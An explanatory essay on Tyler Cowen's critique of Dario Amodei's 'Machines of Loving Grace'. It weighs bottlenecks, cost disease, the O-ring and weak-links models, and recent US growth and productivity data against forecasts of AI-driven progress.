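# Tyler Cowen's bottleneck critique of Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

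## Amodei's essay and Cowen's reply

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that very capable AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The economist Tyler Cowen replied on his blog that month that progress would be slower, because people, institutions and laws hold it back more than Amodei allows. Economists call such a limit a bottleneck, meaning an input or step whose scarcity limits output no matter how plentiful everything else becomes. Neither man doubts that AI will be extremely capable, but they disagree about how fast progress would follow.

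Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has worked in biology and neuroscience. Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok, according to the Mercatus Center's profile *Tyler Cowen*. In April 2025, about six months after the exchange, Anthropic named Cowen to a council of economists that advises it on AI's effects on work and growth, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*.

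### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, so it can order materials or direct an experiment as well as answer questions. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it can also run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

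The 5-to-10-year period starts only when such a system exists, not in October 2024 or with the release of an impressive chatbot. Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026 or could take much longer, and he set the question aside. He also assumed that the AI would be aligned, meaning it acts as its makers intend, because his subject was the good outcome.

### Five limiting factors

Amodei rejects two extreme views before giving his own. The first is that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He thinks practical limits would prevent this, since building hardware and running experiments would still take time. The second is that data and social factors already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, that a large group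 of very smart people would solve much faster.

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find the ground between them. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to think about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short once intelligence is abundant.

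Amodei lists five "limiting factors", his term for bottlenecks. The first is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells and animals take time, and many experiments must wait for the result of an earlier one, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence cannot shorten. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by speeding up work on a bigger accelerator.

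Amodei also lists intrinsic complexity as an obstacle. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the length of a reliable forecast rises only with the logarithm of the precision of the starting measurements. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds the same fixed amount of time to the forecast. His list also includes physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information.

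Cowen took up the remaining factor, "constraints from humans", in which Amodei includes legal requirements on clinical trials, people's unwillingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although these inventions worked. An aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to overcome such obstacles, so more capability does not remove them directly.

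Amodei thinks these other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but that over time it "routes around" them, although some never disappear completely and physical laws remain absolute limits. For example, a new laboratory method might replace slow animal experiments. AI might also help improve the clinical trial system, or help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He thinks powerful AI will probably build still smarter AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will by then set the pace of science.

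Much of Amodei's optimism rests on the claim that AI can find ways around obstacles. For technical obstacles, he cites AlphaFold, the protein-structure system whose creators won a Nobel Prize, as a small proof of principle. For legal and political obstacles, he mostly describes things an AI might do. His closest precedent is the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, but during an emergency.

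### What Amodei predicts, and how firmly

In his main prediction, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at ten times the present rate or more. He estimates that there is now about one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. At that tenfold rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

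Amodei gives several reasons to think that talent is the scarce input in major biological discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects often began as afterthoughts with little money. And since many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, AI systems could work on them in parallel.

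Some of this evidence also supports Cowen's argument. Amodei notes that a lack of support from the scientific community held up promising work for years, such as the research behind mRNA vaccines. In that case, somebody had the idea but an institution failed to back it, and it isn't obvious that more ideas would have fixed the problem.

Amodei does not predict a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments have a delay that cannot shrink to nothing and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, through massive parallel work, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. For the compressed century, he lists prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He admits that he has no rigorous method for this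 list and expects to be wrong in the details. In August 2026 he conceded in a post that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Transformer quoted the post in *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*.

Amodei says he is less confident that AI can address growth and inequality than that it can invent technologies, because an economy involves many human constraints and a lot of intrinsic complexity. Corruption and weak institutions make the problem harder in poor countries. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

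Amodei describes growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a "dream scenario", not what happens by default. Half of it would come from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the natural spread of new technology. As a precedent, he cites the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century. He adds that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a head, income would reach only about $5,000 after five years and roughly $12,400, which is close to China's level, after ten, so even in this scenario catching up would take most of the decade. Population growth would lower both figures.

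Readers disagreed about whether Amodei was forecasting at all. He had written in a footnote that a "tame" future is good for society, since people can absorb only so much change at once. In *AI #86*, a round-up of reactions from that month, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Matthew Barnett's objection that a prediction should describe what is likely, whether or not society is ready to hear it. Another reader took the essay only as a description of a desirable future. The biology claim, at least, is a conditional prediction, and Amodei calls it one.

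### Two sentences from Cowen

Amodei had anticipated Cowen's objection. The second extreme view he described was that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and in the essay's sixth footnote he named Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who had raised it "as a serious concern". He wrote that he doubted either man fully held the view, and that he didn't think it was crazy. Yglesias also reviewed drafts of the essay and suggested one of its more optimistic points, that biomedical inventions have an unusually good record of reaching the people who need them.

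Cowen's Marginal Revolution post, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, consists of one long excerpt from "Machines of Loving Grace" and two sentences of his own. The excerpt is the passage about pilots, planes and the marginal returns to intelligence, in which Amodei reasons most like an economist. Cowen writes that he expects slower progress because people's flaws and today's institutions and laws are "more binding" than Amodei supposes. In the other sentence, he says he agrees with much of the essay. He gives no figure and doesn't say whether he means progress in science or in the economy.

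Many other critics thought Amodei's forecast was too modest. In Mowshowitz's round-up, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reads Amodei's vision as a lower bound on what AI could do if the biggest risks went away, and Paul Crowley finds it strange that a million Nobel-level minds thinking at 100 times human speed would not produce science-fiction results almost immediately. Only the essayist T. Greer comes close to Cowen's view, doubting that technical progress would turn into economic gains within 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz dismisses Greer's objection as a failure to appreciate what powerful AI means. That reply doesn't fit Cowen, who says his views involve no pessimism about what the models can do.

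Cowen made his full argument elsewhere. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview from the Progress Conference 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why AI would not cause explosive growth. Cowen (2025) then set out the same case in numbered points in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a post of 3 February. In it, he argues against the general expectation of a rapid take-off, a sudden speed-up in growth or technical progress, and does not name Amodei. Some of the views he disputes in the post and the interview are not Amodei's. For instance, Patel asked about growth of 20% or more across whole economies, which Amodei never predicts for rich countries.

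Cowen's and Amodei's lists of bottlenecks overlap a good deal. *The Economist* quoted Cowen in 2025 naming energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and "institutional sluggishness" as possible bottlenecks. He reposted the passage on Marginal Revolution as *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). Amodei also lists data, and three of the other four would fit under his category of constraints from humans. But Cowen added that weaknesses in the other factors hold people back more as AI gets stronger, whereas Amodei expects those factors to limit progress less over time.

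Amodei and Cowen both accept that extra intelligence brings diminishing gains if everything else stays fixed. They disagree about whether abundant intelligence can loosen laws, habits and institutions within a few years, or whether these will change at a human pace however capable AI becomes. Cowen told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. This example bears directly on Amodei's hopes for poor countries, but much less on whether AI can find a better cancer drug.

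### Forecasting science and forecasting GDP

Amodei's and Cowen's numbers measure different things. Amodei mainly forecasts scientific progress, in years of biology, while Cowen mainly forecasts growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point, which would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Cures for several major diseases could arrive in the same decade without contradicting him, since a cheap cure may do far more for people's lives than for the value of measured output.

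Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, makes a similar point about cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending as other sectors improve. Cost disease can keep total growth low even while AI transforms large parts of the economy and living standards rise a great deal. Coey advises looking at how much AI raises productivity in each sector and paying less attention to the total.

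Amodei comes closest to giving a growth figure for rich countries in another footnote, where he says he has heard that an extra 0.5% or 1% of productivity growth a year would transform the finances of American programmes such as Medicare. He adds that gains in his scenario could be much larger. He and Cowen therefore still disagree about growth, though Amodei never gives a figure for his own view.

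Cowen's and Amodei's estimates can be compared most directly on drug development. Cowen told Patel that a drug which might have taken 20 years would come in 10, and would still have to go through trials and regulation at the end. Amodei's essay allows for delays of about one year per drug when a treatment works very well. He later repeated the figure for clinical trials in an interview that Ruxandra Teslo criticises in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. If trials took one year, Cowen's ten-year estimate would require discovery and laboratory work to take most of the other nine, yet AI should shorten that work most.

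Cowen is talking about how long one drug takes, while Amodei's tenfold claim is about the number of discoveries per year, which could rise through parallel work even if each discovery took as long as before. Cowen doesn't need to dispute the tenfold figure to make his argument. In his February 2025 post, he supposes that AI multiplies the rate of good drug ideas by exactly ten, and argues that the rate of approval would then be what matters.

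## Theory: how scarce inputs could hold back the gains from AI

Cowen's theoretical case for slow growth rests on cost disease, bottlenecks and the O-ring model of production. He never calculates their effects on growth, and in his February 2025 post he calls his estimate of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year "very much a guess". Simple arithmetic can show how far each argument supports that estimate.

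### Cost disease

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained cost disease with live music. A string quartet needs four players today, as it did two centuries ago, but their wages have to keep up with those in industries where productivity has risen, or they would leave for other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying tickets, the sector with slow productivity growth takes a growing share of spending and slows growth in the whole economy. *AI anxiety*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, predicts the same for AI, with spending shifting to health care, education and in-person experiences.

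Cowen thinks about half of the US economy will be slow to use AI. He told Patel that government consumption is about 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6% to 7%, and that nonprofits, for which he gave no figure, would bring the total to half. He said these numbers were guesses. The three figures add up to about 45%, but the categories overlap. Government consumption includes public schools and veterans' hospitals, and hospitals and universities account for most nonprofit spending. Without double counting, the total is probably nearer 40%. But Cowen left out construction, restaurants and other private industries with slow productivity growth, so half may still be a reasonable guess.

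Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in the fast half of the economy and 1% in the slow half. At first the whole economy grows by 5.5%, the average of the two. After that, growth depends on what people buy. In the most extreme case, they always buy the two halves' output in the same proportions. Workers then move into the slow half, and its share of spending reaches about 70% after ten years and 85% after twenty, so growth falls to 3.7% and then to 2.4%. If people buy more of whatever has become cheap, growth falls more slowly or not at all.

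Cowen's forecast amounts to growth of about 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual 2%. For growth to start at that rate, the fast half of the economy could grow by only 4% a year, which is slow for the industries that adopt AI most readily. So for at least the first decade or so, his forecast requires something to hold back the fast half as well as the slow half.

Patel instead objected that barbers' wages rise with everyone else's because the supply of workers is limited, but AI could give every barbershop 1,000 times as many. Cowen replied that cost disease is only one case of his wider point, that other inputs hold an economy back more as intelligence becomes plentiful. This wider point doesn't depend on a shortage of workers, so his reply moves the argument from cost disease to bottlenecks.

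Patel's point is strong for computer work, such as hospital billing or university administration. It is weaker for haircuts, which need hands, and for services people buy partly because a person provides them.

### Bottlenecks and new drugs

Cowen's main example of a bottleneck is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The number of new drugs each year can't exceed either the number that laboratories discover or the number that the system can test and approve. If laboratories find 60 good candidates a year and the system can handle 80, a tenfold increase in discovery would raise the number of new drugs only from 60 to 80 and leave 520 candidates waiting.

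Testing also limits how much time AI can save on a single drug. If discovery takes four years and testing takes eight, making discovery ten times faster shortens the total from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would leave eight years of testing.

Amodei disputes the eight years. He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Regulators can also approve very effective drugs faster. Amodei thinks they could arguably have approved even the COVID vaccines in two months instead of nine. If testing took only the year he allows for, the 12 years in the example would shrink to 1.4.

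In Cowen's example, AI produces more drug ideas, while Amodei expects it to produce better drugs. Better drugs would also shorten the queue for human trials, because most drugs that enter them fail. If fewer failed, the same number of trials would lead to more approvals.

But a large benefit doesn't always show up quickly. Covid vaccine researchers in 2020 could count infections within months because the virus was spreading fast. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's might need years of follow-up however well it works. Researchers also need many patients to detect rare side effects. Amodei recognises the problem for drugs against ageing, which plays out over decades. He hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will reduce the need for repeated human trials. That could happen, but his vaccine example doesn't show it.

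Cowen also counts slow adopters and employees who hate AI as bottlenecks. He told Patel that new nuclear power could take ten years or more and would supply only a small part of the energy that explosive growth needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a response to the interview, agreed that energy is a plausible bottleneck but added that an economy would have grown a great deal before it reached this limit.

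### The O-ring model

The O-ring model gets its name from the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer described production as a series of steps in which a mistake at any one can ruin the product. A simplified version of his formula is:

output = A × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and A is the output when every step goes perfectly.

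In a job with four steps, AI might do three at a quality of 0.95 each and a person might do the fourth at 0.7. With A set to 1, output is 0.60. If better AI raises the quality of its three steps to 0.999, output rises to 0.70. Further improvements in AI can't raise output above that while the person's work stays the same.

Cowen describes the model more loosely. He writes that the "worst performer" sets the level of productivity, like a basketball team's weakest defender, whose opponent can keep taking open shots. Taken literally, this would fix output at 0.7, so better AI would add nothing. The improvement adds 16% in Kremer's formula, and would add the same percentage if the person's work were flawless. The gain is small because the AI steps were already nearly perfect. If they had started at 0.5, raising them to the same final quality would have multiplied output by eight, even with the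 person still at 0.7.

Kremer's model supports Cowen only once AI is already good at its own steps, which Cowen expects soon. He thinks people will then be the worst performers, and that AI will improve their work only slowly. In his view, people won't notice how much better each new model is, and much of the extra intelligence will be wasted when AI works with them. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that need no human collaborator.

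However, AI could take over the person's step. With all four steps at 0.999, output would be 0.996. Better AI also gives firms more reason to attempt this, because in Kremer's formula an improvement to the weakest step adds more to output when the other steps are good.

Amodei expects both situations, one after the other. He thinks that while AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% will make people more productive and better paid, and will expand to keep almost everyone employed. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds.

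### What IQ does for wages

Cowen also argues that if intelligence raised productivity a lot, people with high IQs should earn far more than others, but he told Patel that the returns to IQ in wages are "amazingly low". He thinks very successful people combine eight or nine strengths, of which IQ is only one. He was already playing down IQ in 2007, when he pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *Is IQ what is truly scarce?* that Venetian painting was much better centuries ago, and doubted that Venetians' IQs had fallen since.

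Labour economists find a larger effect than Cowen's remark to Patel suggests. In *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (2007), Jay Zagorsky estimated that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year among Americans of similar background, or about $3,500 to $9,200 for a 15-point gap. In *Returns to Skills around the World* (2015), Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared workers' wages with their scores on a test of numeracy, which is related to IQ but distinct from it. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between the middle of the range and the top sixth, earned 18% more on average across more than 20 countries and 28% more in the United States. Cowen's later description of the link as "quite modest" is defensible, but his description of the returns in the interview as "pretty insignificant" goes too far.

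Wages are a poor measure of how much intelligence benefits a whole economy. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations, and the rest goes mostly to consumers. A scientist who discovers a major drug may earn little more than a colleague who discovers nothing. Amodei's argument is about such discoveries, so a low average return to IQ is weak evidence against it.

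Patel asked why AI couldn't have the other strengths too, since it could be more conscientious than any person and work around the clock. Cowen agreed that AI would be both smart and conscientious, and repeated his estimate of half a point.

### More minds, more growth?

Mowshowitz thinks Cowen commits a "lump of intelligence" fallacy. The name comes from the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that newcomers can only take jobs from others. By analogy, Cowen would be assuming that the world has a fixed amount of use for intelligence. Cowen makes the slightly different claim that more intelligence brings diminishing gains when other inputs are scarce, which Amodei also accepts. The criticism does apply if Cowen expects those inputs, and the uses people find for intelligence, to stay much the same for decades.

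Patel pressed the point by citing the work of Charles (Chad) Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In Jones's best-known model, growth comes from ideas, which people produce and everyone can use at the same time. A larger population therefore means more ideas and a richer world. Patel argued that if AI counts as a huge increase in population, the model predicts explosive growth.

Cowen rejected the model, saying it relied too much on one factor. He said Renaissance Florence produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people. The modern world has far more people with money and education, he said, yet most fields were becoming less innovative until recently. He wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. But he accepted that a much smaller population would make today's economy impossible, and called the effects of population growth and decline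 "oddly asymmetric".

Cowen's evidence is weaker than it looks, because Jones (2026) offers an explanation for it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones notes that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and suggests that new technologies such as electricity and computers may have kept it from slowing as ideas got harder to find. In Jones's model, too, a one-off doubling of the population would raise growth only temporarily. Lasting acceleration requires the number of researchers to grow faster and faster, or machines to take over the research. Copies of an AI could multiply much faster than people do, and we can't infer from Cowen's historical examples what would happen then.

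### Jones's weak links

Jones's newer work gives Cowen more support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which either people or machines can do each task, but every task is essential. Plenty of one task's output can't make up for a shortage of another's, so the scarcest task, or "weak link", limits total output.

Jones illustrates this with an economy of two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard. In his example, total output Y depends on the output X of each task:

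Y = 1 / (1/X_easy + 1/X_hard)

If AI makes the output of the easy task infinite, Y rises only as far as X_hard. The economy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the easy task's original share of output. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. If AI made the output of half of all work unlimited, total output would double.

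We can use Jones's formula to check Cowen's guess of half a point of extra growth a year, which would make an economy about 10% larger after twenty years. AI would produce that gain by making a little under a tenth of the economy's work free. If it made half the work free over the same twenty years, it would add about 3.5 points a year, seven times Cowen's figure. Weak links therefore justify his figure only if AI automates rather little work or does so very slowly.

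Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace from American data going back to 1950. They find that if automation continues as it has in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, which is slower than Cowen expects. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links.

Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version in which output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might come after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13% by 2040 in the model's fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Jones went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to become a paid employee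 of Anthropic, Amodei's company, which had approached him after his article was in proofs.

### Why double-digit growth is unlikely

Economists who doubt that growth will explode can still expect much faster growth than Cowen does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they stress would already be massive. In 15 years, an economy doubles at 4.7% annual growth, but grows by about 45% at Cowen's 2.5% and 35% at the usual 2%.

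Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In an ordinary textbook model, adding more and more machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there aren't enough workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears. They doubt it will happen soon because several things would all have to go right:

- AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy.
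- People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, and not shift their money to goods that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Somebody would have to buy all the extra output, and firms would have to invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave the gains intact.
- AI would have to automate research well enough for technology itself to advance explosively.

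The condition about buyers adds a bottleneck that Cowen doesn't discuss. In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output going to investment. The consumer market would then shrink as a share of the economy, and AI innovation might no longer earn enough to cover its costs.

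Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is cautious because they would win even if growth reached 12%, well above the level they consider extremely unlikely.

### Replacing people or working beside them

Cost disease, bottlenecks and the O-ring model all depend on some input staying scarce while AI improves. A slow hospital administrator, for example, limits what AI working alongside them can add. If AI can do the administrator's job, the limit moves elsewhere or disappears.

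AI has been taking over longer tasks. Jones cites the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a person needs for the software tasks that AI completes successfully half the time. That length rose from about 9 seconds in 2020 to about 12 hours by mid-2026. This makes it harder to argue, at least in software, that people will remain necessary because AI can't do their work.

Many of Cowen's examples are about authority, however. He told Patel to try sitting down with a committee at a mid-tier state university that was planning how to use AI in the curriculum. The committee could easily produce a report, he said, and the report would sound like GPT-4. But its members would still have to agree to change what the university teaches. Similarly, an AI might assess a drug better than anyone at the FDA, but it couldn't approve the drug unless the law changed.

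## Evidence from past technologies, markets and recent data

Cowen relies on evidence to judge how many years scarce inputs would delay AI's effects, because theory can explain the delay but not its length. He argues that new technologies have usually spread slowly, that US growth has stayed near 2% a year through earlier upheavals, and that market prices suggest investors do not expect a rapid transformation. Nearly two years of data have come in since he made these arguments, including some from programming, the work where AI is strongest.

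### How fast AI is spreading

Cowen's main historical comparison is electricity, which he says arguably took up to 40 years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster but doesn't say by how much. He told Patel that organisations which use AI badly would not disappear at once, and guessed that replacing them would take 30 years. He trusts AI researchers on what the models will be able to do, but trusts people who study past technologies on how AI will spread into actual use.

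The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but at the turn of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved them little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

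AI users need no new wiring, so they can start much sooner. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 39% of working-age Americans were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The personal computer and the internet spread more slowly. However, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at work as "widespread but shallow". Workers use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Some people use it while others with very similar jobs don't, so the models' limited ability probably isn't what holds back the non-users, which supports Cowen's critique.

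Starting to use AI is also only the first step. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Factory owners had to do the same with electricity. As Anthropic customers, the companies in the study are probably ahead of most firms in using AI.

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than Cowen's comparison with electricity might suggest. It rose roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025 and reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. These sales show that customers are buying AI quickly, but they don't measure how much more those customers produce with it.

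Suppose an insurance company pays $1 million for AI. GDP counts what each firm adds to the inputs it buys from others. If the insurer produces no more than before, its contribution falls by $1 million while those of the AI company and its suppliers together rise by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. If AI helps the insurer produce an extra $5 million worth of insurance, GDP rises by $5 million, even though the AI company's revenue is the same as in the first case.

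Revenue can also understate the gains, because some users would have paid far more than the price and others pay nothing. Even so, $17 billion a quarter is only about 0.2% of US GDP, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad.

### The 2% record

Cowen writes that there have been remarkably few years in which US growth was far from 2%, despite wars, the Great Depression and enormous changes in technology. He admits that he can't explain why, and advises anyone else who can't not to be confident in a forecast far from 2%.

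Growth in single years has varied more than Cowen suggests. GDP fell by about 13% in 1932 and rose by nearly 19% in 1942. Total GDP also grew by more than 3% a year on average in the second half of the 20th century, partly because the population was growing. Growth per person has been steady when averaged over decades. This still supports Cowen's argument, since neither electricity nor the computer raised the average for long. But Jones, who also stresses this record, thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links in the economy.

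Patel offered two counterexamples. The first was the Industrial Revolution, which would have seemed impossible to a farmer in 2000 BC. Cowen joked that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time, and later said that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5% a year. That is slow by modern standards but many times faster than what came before. The 150-year record begins after this change, so it can't rule out another. But the Industrial Revolution took generations, which fits Cowen's view that such change is slow.

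Patel's other example was China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 a head and is still only a middle-income country. A poor country can grow quickly by copying technology from richer ones, but the United States has no richer country to copy. Patel seemed to suggest that today's rich countries may be as far behind what AI makes possible as China was behind them. For that comparison to hold, AI would first have to produce a large stock of inventions, as Amodei expects.

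China is also a difficult case for Cowen because many of the obstacles to its growth were laws and institutions, which he considers the hardest kind to change, yet the government changed enough of them within a few years to start a long boom. That government faced little organised opposition, however, whereas Cowen expects AI to provoke a "massive fight" in the United States once people see it changing the world they prepared their children for.

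### US growth since the exchange

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes one quarter's pace lasts a whole year, so it exaggerates short swings. The rate was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

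Brown attributes part of the strong third quarter to investment in AI. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not its AI later makes anyone more productive. Cowen's half a percentage point refers to the later gain in productivity. Subtracting the investment from GDP to estimate growth without AI would also be wrong. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, points out that the workers and materials now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle.

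Productivity growth is closer to what Cowen forecasts. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This early estimate may also rise, because the government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%.

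The economist Carl Benedikt Frey considers such figures misleading, because output per hour can rise when firms run their workers and machines harder. He prefers a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for this, which he says grew 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025 (Frey 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*). He calls it labour productivity, but the series measures total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after accounting for hours worked, workers' skills and the amount of equipment.

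The figure has since turned negative. In the August update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the adjusted series fell by 0.42% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the unadjusted series rose by 1.1%. American technology probably did not get worse. The adjusted series swung from an annual rate of plus 2.35% to minus 2.19% within that year, which suggests that it is very noisy. Since that update, the government has also raised its estimate of second-quarter GDP growth from 1.5% to 2.2%.

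A longer period is more informative. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, finds that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. The extra percentage point is twice the increase Cowen forecasts from AI, but little of it appears to come from AI. More equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines account for 1.3 of the 2.5 points. Total factor productivity grew by 0.7% a year, only slightly faster than the earlier 0.5%. Of the four industries that use AI most, only professional services increased its contribution to productivity growth more than other industries did.

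These figures fit Cowen's forecast, but they would also fit an effect of zero. If annual growth typically strays from its average by 1.5 percentage points, it would take about 36 years of data to tell an average of 2.5% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence. Growth of 10% would stand out within a year or two, so the data can already rule out a growth explosion up to now.

They might also miss the early part of a larger boom. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. Li puts growth in output per hour at 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004. If AI raised growth from the later rate of 1.5% to 3.3% for nine years, the gain would be about as large as 32 years of Cowen's extra half point. An earlier technology has therefore raised growth by more than Cowen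 forecasts for AI, but only for about nine years.

### Interest rates and share prices

Markets offer a way to look ahead without waiting for GDP figures. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and companies want to borrow to invest in the boom. Interest rates must then rise until enough people are willing to lend. Economists often write this as:

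r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Cowen's extra half point of growth would raise the rate only from 3% to 3.5%, and the other things that move interest rates could easily hide a change that small.

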